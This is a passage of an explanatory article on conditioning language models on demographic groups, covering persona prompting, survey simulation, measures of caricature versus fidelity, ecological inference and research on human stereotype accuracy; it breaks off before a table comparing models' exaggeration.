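# When conditioning a language model on demographic groups produces caricature instead of fidelity

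## What it means to condition a model on a group, and how to tell caricature from fidelity

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting the next words from the text so far. A description of a person at the start therefore changes what follows. Researchers and companies use this to make models speak as members of social groups, such as women, Republicans or Germans. They also build assistants that respond differently to users based on the group they are known or guessed to belong to. Conditioning a model on a group means making its output depend on a group membership that someone has stated or the system has inferred. The output may resemble what people in the group say, or it may be a caricature that exaggerates the group's distinguishing traits and omits the variety among its members.

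A recent experiment shows the basic set-up. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used an American survey in which 622 online workers had answered 14 questions about climate, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, each on a scale from 1 to 7. For each respondent in the half of the sample kept for testing, they gave a model a short profile, called a persona. One persona was a White man in his thirties, living in the United States, with a college education, who thought of himself as a strong Democrat and a liberal. The prompt then said "Now answer the survey question as this person would", gave the question with its labelled options, and requested a single number. One persona's answer means little, but some three hundred personas form a simulated public that can be compared with the real one.

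### Three ways to condition a model

Current models are trained in two phases, and the difference matters for personas. The first phase produces a base model, which learns to continue documents such as books, news articles and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author because it needs some working model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches convincingly. A description placed before the text conditions a base model in the sense of probability theory, by making some continuations more likely and others less likely. In the second phase, post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters until the assistant gives the kind of replies they want.

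After post-training, a model has a default character. When Bang and colleagues tried to generate life stories with only the prompt "Tell me about yourself", their models described an AI, so the researchers had to ask for the voice of a randomly chosen American adult instead.

Prompting, as in the survey experiment, is the easiest way to condition a model, and it works with any model. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tried three prompts to represent someone from the American South: a question about residence with the answer filled in, a first-person statement ("I currently reside in the South"), and an instruction to answer as if one lived there. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked for an answer "from a group of Democrats", so that the model stood for the group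 as a whole. One variant added the five most similar survey questions and the group's real answers to them.

Training changes the model itself, and here the choice of data decides what the model learns about a group. OpinionGPT, one of the systems that Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, evaluate, consists of eleven small add-ons to a model. Each add-on comes from training on one group's own writing, for instance from a section of the forum site Reddit where Germans answer questions. Suh and colleagues trained on survey results instead: 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its distribution of answers. For each pair, their training procedure reduces the quantity

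Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / m(a) ),

where the sum runs over the answer options, p(a) is the share of the group that chose option a, and m(a) is the probability that the model assigns to it. The sum grows large when many people choose an option that the model treats as unlikely. Training therefore pushes the model to cover every answer that a sizeable part of the group gives, including the less popular ones.

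The third route changes the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, have a model answer a fixed set of questions in different roles, such as an employed person and a retired person. They average the activations for each role, subtract the average over all the roles, and add the resulting vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model reads the prompt and writes its answer. The vector therefore holds only what sets one group apart from the others. They also add a little random noise to imitate differences among people with the same attributes.

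### What people use conditioned models for

Survey simulation is the best-known use, and it is now used outside research. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that product teams consult simulated customers to decide which features to build, marketers estimate demand in different segments, and policy analysts gauge how a population might react to a measure.

Other researchers want text in a group's voice. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, sorted the motives by how much identity matters to the answer. Only a woman can answer "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" from experience. On immigration, identity influences a person's answer but doesn't determine it. A designer who asks about chatbots in therapy may add identities just to collect a wider range of reactions.

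Conditioned models can also be used to label data. Whether a comment is offensive depends partly on who reads it, so a developer may want ratings from several groups without hiring raters from each. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tests this use on Twitter posts rated for intimacy, Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and workplace emails rated for politeness. Real people whose gender, age, race and education are on record rated all three on five-point scales.

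When an assistant adapts to its user, the group label describes the listener rather than the speaker. OpenAI announced one such system in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026). ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the times of day when it is active and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation. If ChatGPT estimates that the user is under 18, it reduces graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play, among other things, even if the user has given an adult's date of birth. Adults wrongly classified as minors can verify their age with a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document.

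### The original hope: algorithmic fidelity

The hope that a short description might be enough to condition a model on a group grew out of work with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Language models were often criticized for absorbing the prejudices in their training text, but Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out of One, Many* that this could be useful. Because the text comes from many kinds of people, they reasoned, a model trained on it should hold many biases, and the right description should call up the bias of the matching group.

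They named this property algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in the model mirror those within human sub-populations. They proposed four criteria:

- Readers cannot tell the model's texts from parallel human ones.
- Readers can infer key elements of the persona from the answer.
- The answer follows naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
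- Relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in comparable human data.

Internet users are not a fair sample of voters. Argyle and colleagues addressed this too, with a method they called silicon sampling. A candidate's vote share equals the probability of a vote for that candidate given a background, averaged over all backgrounds in the population. The model supplies these probabilities and a representative survey supplies the mix of backgrounds, so an unbalanced mix in the training text does no harm as long as the model is right about how people with a given background vote. A caricature would make those probabilities wrong.

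The early results were encouraging. GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the survey's respondents. For Donald Trump, the figures were 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020. In another test, people listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and GPT-3 wrote lists in their place. Raters judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. Low cost explains much of the enthusiasm for this approach, as GPT-3's lists cost $29 to produce.

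But the personas in the voting study held up to ten facts, including party identification and political ideology. It is easy to predict the vote of someone who calls himself a strong Republican, so the study provides little evidence of what race, gender or age would achieve alone. Among pure independents, whose party label doesn't indicate their vote, the correlation between simulated and reported votes in 2020 was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues also said they did not expect the simulated answers to match those of individual people. Later survey comparisons, many of them on newer models, have found that group labels often fail to reproduce real survey answers.

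### Differences between groups and variation within them

Fidelity can be defined more measurably as how closely the model's output for a group matches what members of that group say, in average, spread and structure. Structure means which opinions go together. Williams and colleagues give the example of two policies where supporters of one tend to oppose the other. A model could get the level of support for each policy right and still miss that relationship.

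*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a measure of caricature in free text and takes its definition from writing on drawn caricatures. A caricature exaggerates features that really do distinguish its subject, which makes the subject easier to recognise. A complete distortion is a different kind of failure. If simulated Republicans were to the left of simulated Democrats on taxes, the model would be wrong, but the result would not be a caricature. A difference between personas is not by itself evidence of caricature either, since real groups differ on many questions.

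In numerical answers, caricature can involve two errors. Exaggeration makes the simulated difference between groups larger than the real one, and flattening makes the simulated variation within a group smaller than the real variation. Hedging is the opposite tendency, in which the model spreads answers too evenly over the options and so understates real differences or real agreement.

A single figure, the share of variance that a group explains, responds to all of them. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average. For a population made up of groups, the total variance splits exactly into a part between the groups and a part within them, and

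share explained = between / (between + within).

For two groups of equal size, the between part is the square of half the gap between their averages.

Suppose two such groups answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. Their averages are 3.5 and 4.5, and the standard deviation within each is 1.5. Half the gap between the averages is 0.5, so the between-group variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The within-group variance is 1.5 squared, or 2.25. Group membership therefore explains 0.25 of the total variance of 2.5, or 10%. The table compares these real people with five ways a model might simulate them.

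| | Group averages | Deviation within groups | Between | Within | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.5 and 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 10% |
| Caricature | 3 and 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 64% |
| Exaggeration alone | 3 and 5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 31% |
| Flattening alone | 3.5 and 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 31% |
| Hedging | 3.8 and 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.04 | 3.61 | 1% |
| Gap and spread both halved | 3.75 and 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 10% |

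The overall average is 4 in every row, so checking it would not reveal any of the errors. With flattening alone, each group's average is also correct. The share explained is wrong in that case, but it doesn't show which error occurred, because doubling the gap and halving the deviation both raise it to 31%. In the last row, the model understates the gap and the spread within groups in equal proportion, so the share is correct despite both errors. A sound comparison therefore reports the gap, the spread within groups and the share separately, as Bang and colleagues do.

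A real share of 10% is plausible. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) used regression to measure how well human annotators' attributes predict their labels. For many language-labelling tasks, all these attributes together explained less than 10% of the variance in the labels.

Human samples also differ from one another by chance, so a simulation shouldn't be expected to match one sample better than a second sample of people would. Bang and colleagues estimate this chance difference by comparing two separate groups of respondents to the same survey. Across their three surveys, the share of variance explained by party was between 1.01 and 1.20 times as large in one group as in the other. A model that overstated the share by a tenth would be hard to distinguish from this chance variation.

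Hedging is easier to see in the full distribution of answers. Suppose 90% of a group agree with a statement and 10% disagree, while the model gives 60% and 40%. Total variation distance, which Meister and colleagues use, is half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.30. This means 30 of every 100 respondents would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match.

Simulated respondents who answer at random can produce the same standard deviation as real people who hold different but settled opinions. To tell these cases apart, Bang and colleagues also measure test-retest reliability, the degree to which a respondent gives the same answer when asked again. They had a human benchmark for the 14-question survey because most of its respondents had answered it again ten days later.

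### How an answer leaves the model

All of these quantities depend on the readout, which is how a researcher gets an answer from the model. The researcher can sample a single reply or look at the probability the model assigns to each option just before it replies. Bang and colleagues used these probabilities for their two open models, where the option digits carried 99.7% of the probability on average. They had no access to the probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so they recorded one sampled answer per question. A researcher can also ask the model for a distribution, as percentages for each option. In the version that Meister and colleagues use, the model then describes the group from outside instead of speaking as a member of it.

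*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variants of these readouts on ten open models from 2024 and 2025. In simulations of the 2017 German election, replacing first-word probabilities with a forced choice among the valid options raised the score for predicting individual votes by an estimated 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for differences between models and answer formats. This was partly because the probability methods produced invalid answers more often.

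Meister and colleagues used a biased coin to test the readout separately from any social group. They told language models, all from 2024 or earlier, how often the coin lands on heads and asked for a flip. The probability that the models assigned to heads was often far from the figure in the prompt. The models came much closer when they stated the distribution or wrote out a run of 30 flips. A lopsided set of probabilities for a persona may therefore come from the readout rather than from how the model represents the group.

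## What group statistics can and cannot say about a person

A model could reproduce a group's average, spread and structure exactly and still give the wrong answer for one of its members. Statisticians have worked for about a century on a closely related problem called ecological inference, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups, usually places. In the standard example, used throughout Cho and Manski's *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (2008), election returns show how many votes each candidate won in a precinct, and the census shows how many of its residents are Black. Because the ballot is secret, nobody has a record of how the Black residents voted.

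### Correlations between places and between people

Sociologists in the 1930s and 1940s often had data only on areas, so they correlated the areas' percentages and drew conclusions about the people living there. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), W. S. Robinson checked this practice against the 1930 US census, which had data on both areas and individuals. He correlated illiteracy with race and with birthplace for everyone aged ten or over.

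| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The near-perfect correlation of 0.946 holds only for regions. By Robinson's counts, 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 3% of white people, so anyone who assumed that a Black person couldn't read would have been wrong about five times in six.

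The correlation between birthplace and illiteracy even changes sign when it is computed across regions instead of individuals. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country, but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Immigrants had mostly settled in the North and West, where native-born people were more likely to be able to read than in the South.

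The two kinds of correlation draw on different parts of the data. The individual correlation depends on how many Black people were illiterate. The correlation between areas depends only on each area's totals, meaning how many residents were Black and how many were illiterate, and many different combinations of people produce the same totals. Robinson gave the exact relationship, which can be rearranged as

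r = ηX · ηY · rₑ + √(1 − ηX²) · √(1 − ηY²) · r_w.

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, rₑ is the correlation between areas, and r_w is the average correlation within areas. The two η terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by area. If both characteristics are spread fairly evenly across the country, the η terms are small and r stays close to r_w, even if rₑ is large. Merging small areas into large ones usually raises rₑ, which is why the nine regions gave stronger correlations than the 48 states.

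Reading rₑ as if it were r later became known as the ecological fallacy. Selvin coined the name in 1958, though the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had described the error in 1939, according to an article that Andrew Gelman quotes in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011).

Income and voting in the United States are a later example. Around 2000, rich states voted for Democratic presidential candidates and poor states for Republicans, but richer voters leaned Republican. Some journalists concluded from the state results that the typical Democrat was well off. *Rich State, Poor State, Red State, Blue State* (Gelman, Shor and colleagues, 2007) compared voting by state with voting by individual income. In the 2004 exit polls, George W. Bush won 36% of voters with incomes under $15,000 and 62% of those with incomes over $200,000. Richer people also leaned Republican within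 states. Incomes vary far more within states than average income varies between them, so the national pattern among voters resembled the pattern within states.

The same study found that income predicted votes strongly in Mississippi, the poorest state, and hardly at all in Connecticut, the richest. Race accounted for about half of this difference. Even in Mississippi, more than 30% of voters in the lowest income category supported the Republicans.

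Patterns like these also go out of date. Karyn Vilbig and Paula England found that high-income white voters have moved steadily towards the Democrats over four decades, according to PsyPost. A persona that votes by the 2004 income pattern would misrepresent many affluent voters today.

### Limits that need no assumptions

Group totals do rule some possibilities out. In 1953 Duncan and Davis showed how to calculate the highest and lowest rates that the totals permit. Suppose a group makes up a share z of the population, and a share y of the whole population does something. The group's own rate, b, must then satisfy

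max(0, (y − (1 − z)) / z) ≤ b ≤ min(1, y / z).

The lower limit applies if everyone outside the group does the thing, so that the group accounts for only the remainder of the total. The upper limit applies if as many people in the group do it as the total permits.

Cho and Manski reproduce the original example, which covers the 409,853 women employed in Chicago in 1940. Of these, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were not white. Even if every non-white woman had been a domestic servant, 6,073 white women must have been servants. The share of white women in domestic service therefore lay between 1.6% and 8.8%, while the share of non-white women could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

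The method gave a useful answer for the majority but none for the minority. This happens often, because a small group contributes little to the total, so the total reveals little about it. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) extends the method to any quantity that runs from 0 to 1 and uses the width of the interval as an index of the risk of an ecological fallacy. Anyone can compute this index from the group data alone before making a claim about individuals.

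### What a single estimate costs

A researcher who wants one number instead of a range has to assume something. Leo Goodman set out the best-known way of doing this, also in 1953. If x is the Black share of a precinct's voters, b the share of Black voters who choose the Democrat and w the share of white voters who do, the Democrat's total share is

y = b · x + w · (1 − x).

This is one equation with two unknowns, and each additional precinct adds one more equation and two more unknowns. Goodman's constancy assumption solves this by taking b and w to be the same in every precinct, apart from chance. If we plot y against x, the precincts then fall along a straight line, whose height gives the estimate for Black voters at x = 1 and for white voters at x = 0.

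Cho and Manski use two invented precincts to show how much estimates of group voting depend on the assumption used. The first has 150 Black and 350 white voters and casts 300 Democratic votes. The second has 350 Black and 430 white voters and casts 400. Under constancy, which assumes that each group votes the same way in both precincts, about 19% of Black voters and 78% of white voters chose the Democrat. In 1991, Freedman and colleagues proposed a rival assumption, the neighbourhood model, in which Black and white voters in the same precinct vote alike. Under that model, 60% of Black voters chose the Democrat in the first precinct and 51% in the second. The totals are compatible with both results, and with any rate from 0% to 100% among Black voters in either precinct.

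Freedman and colleagues proposed their model to show that the assumption produces the answer, not as a serious method. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues that a more general regression can test between the two models, contrary to the common view that data can never distinguish them.

Constancy can fail badly. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives the example of George Wallace, who ran for president in 1968 as a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with large Black populations, so someone who read the regression line naively would conclude that Black voters were his strongest supporters. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. White voters supported him most in places where more Black people lived.

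Gary King's 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* combined Goodman's regression with the bounds, as King agreed in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*. In his model, each precinct has its own b and w, which must lie within that precinct's bounds. The model treats these pairs as draws from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%. Precincts with narrow bounds help locate the distribution, which then helps estimate b and w in precincts with wide bounds.

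The main criticism of King's method is that it doesn't remove Goodman's problem. It lets the rates vary between precincts but assumes they follow the same distribution whatever a precinct's racial mix. This means assuming that Black voters in mostly Black precincts vote, on average, like Black voters in mostly white ones. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that this is equivalent to the assumption Goodman's regression needs. When it is false, both the estimates and their stated margins of error can be wrong. King's defence was that areas in the same data set usually have a lot in common, so it is reasonable to expect their rates to cluster around one value.

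North Carolina's public records list each voter's race and party registration, so estimates made from group totals can be checked against individual records. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods by giving them only the totals for 2,465 precincts. The records showed that 19.5% of white voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated the gap at 72 points. Every method overstated it, and a newer one that accounted for income, education, age and distance from a city reduced the error by only 6 points.

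That is exaggeration in the sense used for personas, and statistical methods produced it from accurate totals of race and party registration. One reason is that Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts had the most influence on the estimate for all Black voters.

The researchers found a similar error when they used real ballot records to study voters who split their ballots between parties. In part of one Wisconsin district in 2020, 16% of Joe Biden's voters also backed the Republican House candidate. The regression estimate was 9%, and the regression also implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had backed that candidate.

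Researchers can also make a weaker assumption and accept a range instead of a single estimate. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) calculates bounds on a group's rate, assuming that the rate changes linearly with the group's share of the area's population. This allows people to vote differently in different surroundings, but the bounds depend on the relationship being linear.

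### One hundred people and a policy

The same difficulty arises when the question is about someone who belongs to two social groups. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 are women, 20 are Black, and 10 are Black women. Overall, 50 people support a policy, including 30 of the women and 14 of the Black people. A pollster might well publish all these figures without reporting how many Black women support the policy.

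At least 4 of the 10 Black women must support the policy, because there are 14 Black supporters and only 10 Black men. All 10 women could support it without contradicting any total, so support among Black women could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. In the table below, each figure for Black women determines the figures for everyone else.

| Added assumption | Black women | Black men | Other women | Other men |
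|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: lowest possible figure | 40% | 100% | 65% | 25% |
| Black women answer like women in general | 60% | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Black women answer like Black people in general | 70% | 70% | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| The gender gap is equally large among Black people and others | 80% | 60% | 55% | 35% |
| None: highest possible figure | 100% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

Support is 10 points higher among women than in the whole population and 20 points higher among Black people, so adding both shifts to the overall 50% gives the additive prediction of 80%. This prediction is right if there is no interaction, meaning that being a Black woman makes no difference beyond the two separate shifts. It also relies on women making up half of the Black people and half of everyone else, as they do in this example. If Black people were overrepresented among the women, the shift for women would already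 include part of the shift for Black people, and adding the two would count that part twice.

Using one identity instead of two may seem more cautious, but it requires a stronger assumption because it implies a large interaction between the two. If Black women answer like women in general, race makes no difference among women, and the totals then imply a 50-point gap between Black men and other men. If they answer like Black people in general, gender makes no difference among Black people but a 25-point difference among everyone else.

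Cho and Manski describe a rule for researchers who have no further information, which is to choose the result that can come about in the most ways. Here that means counting the sets of 50 supporters that fit all the totals. The most common number of Black women in these sets is 8, so the rule also favours 80%. But only about 42% of the possible sets contain 8 Black women, which is weak support for a claim about real people. Finding the actual figure requires surveying enough Black women, and such surveys can also show how often real groups combine additively.

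### Which group should count?

Suppose a good survey finds that 80% of Black women support the policy. A particular Black woman may also be a retired nurse, a Baptist and a resident of Ohio, and support may differ in each of those groups. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In one of his examples, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, but they support opposite conclusions about whether John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, should go.

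Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It most obviously affects those who define probability as a frequency within a class, but Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it also affects the other main interpretations of probability, except those that place so few limits on a person's beliefs that they offer no guidance. His answer was to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, a claim such as "there is an 80% chance that she supports it" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that she is a Black woman".

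Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, had earlier advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This often works, but it doesn't always pick out one class. In the example of the 100 people, the published figures cover women and Black people, and neither class is inside the other. Narrow classes also contain few people, so their rates are uncertain, and a full description fits only the person in question. Statisticians can make the figures for a small group more stable by using data from larger groups, but they still have to decide which larger groups resemble it.

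In Robinson's census data, 16% of Black people nationally were illiterate, but in New England the figure was about 5%. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed the same census and found that the states' racial and immigrant make-up couldn't explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. State laws that segregated schools had strong effects on illiteracy, most of all among Black people. Allowing for differences between states also considerably weakened the association between race and illiteracy among individuals. The paper warned of an "individualistic fallacy", attributing to people's own characteristics what depends on where they live.

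### From a rate to an answer

When a system answers a survey question on behalf of one person, group statistics don't determine which of that person's groups it should use or how it should combine them. Even if the system makes both choices well, it only gets the rate at which similar people give each answer, which doesn't establish how this person would answer.

Even if the additive figures in the example are exactly right, a system that gives each person the most likely answer for their race and gender will produce a caricature. It will answer yes for all the women and all the Black men, and no for all the other men. These answers will be correct for 62 of the 100 people, but they will show support of 100% among women and 20% among men, when the true figures are 60% and 40%. The gap between men and women grows from 20 points to 80, and all disagreement among women disappears.

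If the system instead draws each answer at random in the right proportions, it will reproduce the groups' figures on average but will get only 54 people's answers right. That is acceptable for a simulated survey, where only the totals matter, but it makes little sense for an assistant talking to one woman, whose opinion doesn't depend on a random draw. The system could report the 80% and the group it describes, without guessing her answer.

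Facts about the particular person, called individuating information, can improve the guess. If she has supported three similar policies, that may predict her view of this one better than her race and gender do. Most such facts only place her in a narrower group, so the earlier difficulties remain, with fewer people to count. But a system that has her own answer to the question doesn't need to infer her opinion from any group.

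## How accurate people's stereotypes are, and how models compare

People also judge strangers by the groups those strangers belong to, and psychologists have measured how accurate these judgments are. Their results provide a baseline for judging language models, which learned about groups largely from text that people wrote. A model that exaggerates the differences between Republicans and Democrats may still be at least as accurate as the average voter.

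*Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) defines stereotypes neutrally as people's beliefs about a group and its members, so their accuracy has to be judged from evidence. In everyday speech, the word usually refers to false or unkind beliefs.

### Measuring accuracy

To test a stereotype's accuracy, a researcher has to record the belief and compare it with a criterion, which is independent evidence of what the group is like. Census figures or self-reports from representative samples can serve as the criterion. Jussim and colleagues credit McCauley and Stitt with the first study to meet this standard, in 1978, although the concept of a stereotype dates from the 1920s.

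McCauley and Stitt treated a stereotype as a belief about what distinguishes a group, and they measured it with a diagnostic ratio:

diagnostic ratio = share of the group with the trait / share of all people with the trait.

A ratio of 1 means that the trait doesn't distinguish the group. A person exaggerates if the ratio calculated from their estimates is further from 1 than the real ratio, which is calculated from the criterion. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red hair, which about 10% of people of Irish descent have, compared with less than 2% of the world's population. The real ratio is therefore above 5, even though most people of Irish descent don't have red hair.

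Beliefs about a whole set of traits can go wrong in several ways. Judd and Park (1993), in *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*, separated three errors:

- Valence inaccuracy is an error of level, where people see the group as better or worse than it is.
- Stereotypic inaccuracy is an error about typical traits, where people overrate (or underrate) how strongly the group shows the traits associated with it.
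- Dispersion inaccuracy is an error of spread, where people think the members are more alike, or more varied, than they are.

A model caricatures a group when it overrates the group's typical traits and underrates how much its members vary. Judd and Park recommend a full-accuracy design, in which members of two groups describe themselves and judge both groups on traits typical of each. Researchers can then separate a judge's beliefs about one group from the judge's general habits, such as giving everybody high ratings.

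Researchers then compare beliefs with the criterion in two ways, and much of the dispute about accuracy comes from the difference between them. A correlation shows whether people know which traits are more common or which gaps are larger. A discrepancy score shows how far their estimates are from the true values. Suppose two groups differ by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 points on four questions, and someone believes the gaps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, even though this person believes every gap is twice its real size.

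### Evidence for accuracy and for exaggeration

Jussim and colleagues describe stereotype accuracy as one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology, a claim that relies heavily on correlations. In a tally of more than 50 studies, the average belief of a sample of judges correlated above 0.5 with a well-matched criterion in 95% of cases for race, 94% for gender and 100% for political affiliation. For individual judges, the correlation was above 0.5 in only 18%, 58% and 33% of cases, respectively. Averaging raises the correlation because different people's mistakes partly cancel out.

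Discrepancy scores don't show a general tendency to exaggerate either. In 34 studies of racial, ethnic and gender stereotypes, inaccurate beliefs understated the real difference more often than they overstated it. Stereotypes also have little influence on how people judge an individual once they know something relevant about that person. The average effect is then a correlation of about 0.10, compared with 0.25 without such information.

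Politics is the clearest exception, and defenders of stereotype accuracy accept it. Americans know which party leans which way on an issue, but they typically overstate the difference by at least half a standard deviation. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) collected liberals' and conservatives' own positions on 45 moral questions, and people's beliefs about a "typical liberal" and a "typical conservative". Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, reanalysed the answers and found that the believed gap exceeded the real one by an average of 0.66 points on a six-point scale.

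Beliefs about who belongs to each party can be even less accurate. Ahler and Sood (2018) found that Americans thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when 6% were, and that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when 2% did. Some of this error may have little to do with the parties, because people tend to overestimate small percentages of any kind. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) asked Democrats and Republicans how strongly a typical member of the other party supports political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, people guessed too high on every question.

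The evidence on gender stereotypes is mixed. PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* describes a study by Alice Eagly and a colleague in which shared beliefs were highly accurate, while individuals' beliefs had an average correlation of 0.54 with real differences. People were better at judging whether men or women score higher on a trait than by how much, and they overstated some differences and understated others.

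Eyal and Epley proposed an explanation in 2017 that could reconcile some of these results. The difference people believe exists between groups is the real difference plus some error. The traits that come to mind first are those on which people believe the groups differ most, and these tend to be traits where error has increased the believed difference. In their experiments, people exaggerated how much more socially sensitive women are than men, and they exaggerated less on traits that came to mind less easily. A researcher who tests well-known stereotypes is therefore more likely to find exaggeration than one who tests beliefs about every characteristic in a census table.

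How accurate stereotypes appear can also depend on what they are compared with. Beliefs about national character barely correlate with the results of personality questionnaires, but one study that compared them with behaviour found high accuracy. When people rate their own personality, they may be comparing themselves with their compatriots, which would hide differences between countries.

A criterion also can't confirm people's explanation for a difference. In 2013, American men averaged 531 points out of 800 in the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admissions test, and women averaged 499. The belief that men scored higher is accurate. But, as Bordalo and colleagues point out, such scores also reflect effort and the investment of others, so they don't establish a difference in innate ability. Whether it is fair to act on an accurate stereotype is a separate question.

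### Seeing other groups as uniform

People tend to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own, a bias called the out-group homogeneity effect. This difference alone doesn't show which judgment is wrong, since people might overestimate the variety in their own group. In *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability*, Judd, Ryan and Park compared such judgments with the spread of self-ratings in random samples of each group. Participants underestimated the out-group's variety relative to their own group's, and overestimated how closely out-group members fit the stereotype.

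People, like models, can underestimate the variety within a group, even their own. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) cites a study in which Republicans and Democrats underestimated the variation in political views within both parties.

### A formula for exaggeration

Bordalo and colleagues argue that stereotypes exaggerate because thinking about a group brings to mind the traits that set it apart from a comparison group, even if few members have them. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, but that is the age bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States, so people picture Floridians as old.

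An experiment with 301 participants tested the role of the comparison group. Participants looked at 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. In one version, 13 children in each group wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. In the other, the girls' shirts were the same but the boys' green shirts were blue, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. When asked which colour was most common in a group, 35% of participants in the first version wrongly chose the rarer colour, compared with 46% in the second, where the rarer colour distinguished the group. Five of six samples in experiments of this type showed the predicted effect, but only three of five did when the traits had a natural order.

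For averages on a numerical scale, the theory leads to an approximate formula:

believed average = (1 + g) × group's real average − g × comparison group's real average.

The number g measures exaggeration and equals 0 when beliefs are accurate. Call the two real averages A and B, with A the higher. Rearranging the formula gives

believed A = A + g(A − B)

believed B = B − g(A − B).

Each belief therefore moves away from the other group by g times the real gap. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

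believed gap = (1 + 2g) × real gap.

This assumes that g is the same for both groups. If g differs between them, the factor is 1 plus the sum of the two values. The invented survey used earlier to define caricature had real averages of 3.5 and 4.5. With g at 0.5, people would believe the averages were 3 and 5, the same as in the caricature.

When two groups have the same average but one is more varied, the theory predicts that people will overestimate that group's variety rather than flatten it. Bordalo and colleagues suggest this may be why some people picture immigrants to the United States as either unskilled or very highly skilled.

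They tested the formula on the moral questions and on ten issues from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey. The believed gap was larger than the real one in 109 of 111 cases, each covering one issue in one year. Beliefs about a group also depended on the other group's average, in the direction the theory predicts.

The sizes of the weights fit the formula less well. The weight on a group's own average should be above 1, and the two weights should add up to 1. For beliefs about conservatives, the estimated weights were 0.96 and −0.58, a sum of 0.38. For beliefs about liberals, they were 0.73 and −0.25, a sum of 0.48. So if both groups' real averages are a point higher on one issue than on another, people's beliefs about each group are less than half a point higher. People seem to place each side at a fairly constant position whatever the issue, which the formula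 doesn't account for.

### Applying the formula to language models

Jeoung and colleagues used ten ANES questions to estimate g for six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, so their results describe older models. They asked each model 20 times where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on each issue. Survey respondents had answered the same questions about the parties and had also given their own positions. The table shows the results for people and for the four models with published values for individual topics. The medians are calculated from those values.

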